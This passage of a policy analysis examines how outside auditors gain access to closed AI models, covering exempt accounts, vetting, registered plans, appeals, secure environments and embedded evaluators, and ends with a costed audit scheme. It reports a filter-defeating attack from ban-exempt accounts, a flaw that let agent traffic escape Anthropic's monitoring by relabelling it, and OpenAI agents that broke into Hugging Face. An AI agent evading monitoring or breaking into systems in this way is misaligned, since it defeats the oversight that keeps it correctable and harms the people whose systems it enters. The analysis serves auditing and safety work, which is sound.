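The exemption let the institute find a weakness that an ordinary researcher would have had little chance of finding. Both companies then developed defences against the attack. However, the institute measured only the strength of the filters, and a real attacker would also have to keep replacing banned accounts. The published costs of $330 and $210 leave out this expense, which could be the attacker's largest under the earlier formula for the price of a flag.

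An attacker is unlikely to get such an account, because providers can reserve them for a few government bodies they know well. Misuse would require a dishonest employee or a stolen password. But the consequences could be serious, since the attack needed little more than permission to make repeated failed attempts. It also took expertise, as a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

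Government testers often get deeper access to a model as well as an exemption from the usual limits. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent using versions of the models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The institute could also read the written reasoning of the model that monitored safety, whereas an ordinary account would have shown only whether a filter had blocked a request, not why. It found over a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes.

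The provider can still refuse to take part. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and in September Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. A year earlier, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had said that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. Testing after release can still find faults, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

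### Vetting by universities and public bodies

When the provider chooses who may test its models, it can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) raises this concern and adds that developers may not staff the selection process well enough, or run it openly enough, to earn trust. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted bodies such as universities decide instead.

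No AI company discussed here lets outsiders decide who counts as an auditor. Anthropic accepts a professional accreditation as evidence, but it still makes the final decision.

A closer example will come from Britain, where creating images of child sexual abuse is illegal whatever the purpose. Neither developers nor child protection groups can therefore directly test whether a model will produce them. AISI describes new measures that will let the government authorise a small number of organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. The government has to do the vetting because a company cannot permit anyone to break the criminal law.

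The quality of outside vetting depends on the body that does it. A university knows whether someone is on its staff, but may know little about what that person does with an API key. If one serious abuse could end access for all its researchers, the university would have more reason to check. But it would also be more cautious about vouching for unusual projects, and might turn away the same people the provider would. Independent artists and journalists would need some other body to vouch for them.

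A provider would find it harder to exclude a critic approved by a respected body, although the provider would still control the critic's account. Vetting does not change the model or what is logged, so an approved auditor can test exactly what the public uses, but the provider can still read the auditor's questions.

### Plans registered in advance

Under the registration plan of Longpre and colleagues, a researcher files the subject, timetable and expected rule-breaking before the first query. If the account is later flagged, reviewers can compare its traffic with that filing instead of with the average customer's traffic. For example, they would expect a registered bias audit to contain thousands of near-identical CVs, but not questions about explosives.

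The cybersecurity programmes already contain parts of a registration system. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access to name their testing team and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test beforehand. These programmes cover only the use of Claude to test other systems, and registration for audits of the models themselves is still a proposal.

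Attackers can easily invent a plausible plan, so registration does little to keep them out unless someone later checks their traffic against the plan. Registration also tells the provider in advance what the auditor will ask. To limit this, the auditor could deposit the full questions with an independent body and give the provider only the subject, the dates and the number of queries. The provider would still see each question when it arrived, but could not tune the model to it beforehand.

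Registration suits a fixed list of questions better than an exploratory audit. An auditor who gets an odd answer will want to follow it up immediately with questions that aren't in the registered plan. A sensible plan would reserve perhaps a tenth of the query budget for them.

### Independent appeals

An appeal can shorten a wrongful suspension, but at present the companies judge their own mistakes. In an e-mail that Fintable (2026) posted online, Anthropic invited members of its cybersecurity programme to report suspected false positives through a form, and said its own team would review the reports. OpenAI also sends complaints about blocked requests to its own support staff.

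An independent reviewer would need to see the flagged prompts and the provider's reasons for acting. The reviewer would also need the power to restore the account, because a provider could ignore a recommendation when it finds the researcher a nuisance. None of the providers discussed here offers an appeal to such a reviewer.

The speed of an appeal matters as much as its independence. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most evaluations. The 30-day appeal that Longpre and colleagues suggested could take longer than the whole evaluation. Even log4j's 11-day wait would have used up more than a third of those 28 days. An appeal works better for a researcher with a long-term project than for one testing a model before its release.

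The reviewer would be one more person who had seen the test questions, or at least the flagged ones. An attacker could also appeal, but would have to convincingly explain to the reviewer the traffic that caused the suspension, and few people using stolen cards would try.

### Secure test environments

A provider worried about what an auditor might take away can control where and how the auditor works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to do this. An API can let evaluators use some of a model's internal information without receiving its weights. The provider can restrict each evaluator to what the task needs, record every file they open and operation they perform, and issue accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a supervised room on the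 company's premises.

The January 2026 paper divides access into three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | queries; written reasoning; versions from during training; versions not trained to refuse harmful requests; the option to switch filters off | log probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; filter responses; fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; full access to filters |
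| Information | system prompt; the model's tools; training topics; safeguards and how well the filters perform | methods of the company's own tests; settings used when the model runs | detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | at least 20 business days | the same | more than 20 business days |

Level 1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, Level 2 a large improvement in ability, and Level 3 a model whose release depends on the test results. Charnock and Tlaie's team match the levels to three standards in the EU Code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the Code allows other interpretations.

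The paper calls Level 1 black-box access with minimal information, but this level gives evaluators far more than an ordinary customer gets, including the option to switch filters off. That option would have let Vals AI measure Fable 5's own answers to biology questions instead of recording refusals. Level 2 would restore the log probabilities that some APIs have withdrawn. The paper also notes that rate limits on a commercial API may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

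Outside evaluators have often not had even Level 1 access. Some who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about one week instead of four. When Charnock and Tlaie's team published their paper, outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model, so Level 3 was largely untested. But the team considered Level 2 clearly feasible for companies.

A secure environment makes it hard to steal weights, but the people who work in it still remember what they learned. Deeper access reveals more. Log probabilities, for example, exposed the width of OpenAI's models. The provider still decides whom to admit, and it may keep developing the model during the 20 days, so the public may get a different version from the one tested.

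The provider's audit trail can also record the auditor's questions. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer, could in principle hide the auditor's questions from the provider and the model's weights from the auditor. But enclaves must become more efficient before they can reliably handle very large models, and they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

### Evaluators inside the company

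An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, the system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent's traffic could avoid monitoring if one setting was changed to relabel it. METR thought this would have been hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

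In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to extend the visit from two days to six, but the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

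The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic offered an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors.

Someone with a desk in the building could learn far more than a customer, so most of the safeguards in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* apply to the evaluators themselves. The company can:

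- check their backgrounds and bind them to confidentiality
- give them company-managed computers, and only the access their task requires
- log what they do, compare it with the agreed scope and cut off access quickly if necessary
- keep them away from unrelated work, and screen material before it leaves the building
- make them wait before joining a competitor

The last of these comes from banking. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The paper suggests that strict enough rules could make an evaluator less likely to take secrets to a competitor than the company's own employees, who may be free to change jobs at once.

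Logging can reveal a spy, but it also lets the company follow a critical evaluator's investigation and prepare its reply in advance. One remedy would be to let only a small security team read the logs, and only to investigate a suspected breach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* leaves open who should read them.

The paper tries to protect the evaluators' conclusions by proposing that they publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that make it look bad, and the evaluators would point out any cuts that affected their conclusions. The paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These would undo much of this protection, because a company could use them to suppress the entire report.

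The visits so far have covered how companies use and monitor AI internally, not what customers receive. An evaluator with access to the provider's systems could also inspect the settings that decide which model answers which account. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it could reveal special treatment of auditors that might take thousands of queries to detect from outside.

### A combined scheme

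Each arrangement has a weakness that another could partly make up for.

| Arrangement | Can an attacker get in? | Can the provider shut out a critic? | Does the auditor test the public's model? | Who sees the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-access tier | with a hired or false identity | yes | no | provider |
| Exempt account | unlikely | yes | yes, but with no risk of a ban | provider |
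| Outside vetting | if the body is careless | less easily | yes | provider |
| Registered plan | with a plausible plan | yes | yes, unless the provider prepares for it | provider, perhaps early |
| Independent appeal | by deceiving the reviewer | less easily | yes | provider and reviewer |
| Secure environment | unlikely | yes | perhaps an earlier version | provider, unless an enclave hides them |
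| Embedded evaluator | unlikely, but could learn the most | yes | only if the assessment covers it | provider, through its logs |

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine as often as once in 100,000 answers. The team would need 300,000 queries, which would cost $8,100 at the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier. No provider has tried the following scheme for such an audit, but most of its parts already exist.

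An outside body first checks who the auditors are and what the audit is for. It keeps a copy of the queries, while the provider learns only the subject, the dates and the number of queries.

The provider then exempts the team's account from automatic bans and raises any limit that would stop the work. At Anthropic, for example, the monthly spending cap would be a bigger obstacle than the per-minute limit, because a bill of $8,100 is far above what the two lower tiers allow.

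In return, the team accepts a total spending limit of $10,000, and the account closes automatically after 30 days. A dishonest team could therefore collect at most about 370,000 answers. This is roughly 2 percent of the total in Anthropic's February report and less than half of what DeepSeek used to train its student model. But it is over six times the number Muennighoff and colleagues collected, so the cap prevents large-scale copying but not the copying of a single skill.

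Releasing the queries in instalments would reduce the possible loss. Suppose the provider allows 30,000 at a time, and the outside body reads a random 100 from each instalment before approving the next. If a fraction x of the queries has nothing to do with medicine, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − x)^100.

A team that devotes 5 percent of its queries to programming gets 1,500 useful answers from the first instalment, but has a 99 percent chance of being caught at the first check. A team that devotes 1 percent gets 300 useful answers per instalment and has a 63 percent chance of being caught at each check, so it collects about 470 on average before the body stops it. A small staff can manage to read 1,000 queries over the whole audit.

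Finally, the outside body sends 3,000 similar questions through ordinary accounts during the same month, for about $81. Volunteers who are already customers could lend their accounts. With ten volunteers, each account would send ten questions a day, which should not attract attention. The provider agrees in advance to allow such checks and to restore any account it closes because of them, but does not learn which accounts are used.

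Suppose the declared audit finds no fatal doses, but the version served to the public recommends one in every 1,000 answers. The undeclared sample would then have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. If declared and undeclared queries went to the same version, a single fatal dose would fall in the smaller, undeclared sample only about 1 percent of the time, so finding one there would be good reason to investigate further.

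### What still fails

The random checks catch people who stray from their plan, but they miss anyone whose plan already covers the answers they want to copy. A competitor building a medical chatbot could register this same audit and secretly train on the answers.

Despite this weakness, the scheme adds little to the existing danger of copying, because the competitor has easier options. A proxy service with 448 accounts, each sending 670 queries, could collect the same number of answers without anyone checking a passport or reading a sample.

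The exemption from bans is riskier. The UK institute's attacks succeeded from accounts that let it continue after filters blocked its requests, and the university team's account would do the same. The team's 300,000 queries are less than half the number the institute used against either company, but a better attack might need fewer. An audit about medicine should trigger few flags, so the provider could pause the account after, say, 100 and ask the outside body to review them within a day. That limit would be useless for an audit of weapons questions, where nearly every query might be flagged. Such an audit belongs in a secure environment, with government-vetted testers.

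The undeclared sample also cannot reliably detect faults as rare as those the main audit looks for. It has a 26 percent chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 answers, and a 3 percent chance for one that occurs once in 100,000. A provider could give the declared account a slightly safer model and probably escape detection, as long as the public's version failed less than about once in 1,000 answers. Matching the main audit would take another 300,000 undeclared queries, or 100 each from 3,000 volunteers. An embedded evaluator could look for special treatment directly, if the provider allowed it.

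The scheme also doesn't keep the questions secret for long, because the provider receives them as the audit proceeds. The provider could then correct the model's answers to those questions, so a repeat audit would need new ones.

If providers pay for the outside body, it may become reluctant to approve their critics. If it approves too many people, fraudsters will apply to it instead of to the provider. A provider can also withdraw from the scheme when it dislikes the results, unless a law or contract obliges it to accept the body's decisions.

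The scheme also assumes that auditors know in advance that they will conduct an audit. When Southen noticed Midjourney's copies of film stills, he had no plan to register and no institution to vouch for him. Only an appeal open to ordinary customers would help someone in his position.
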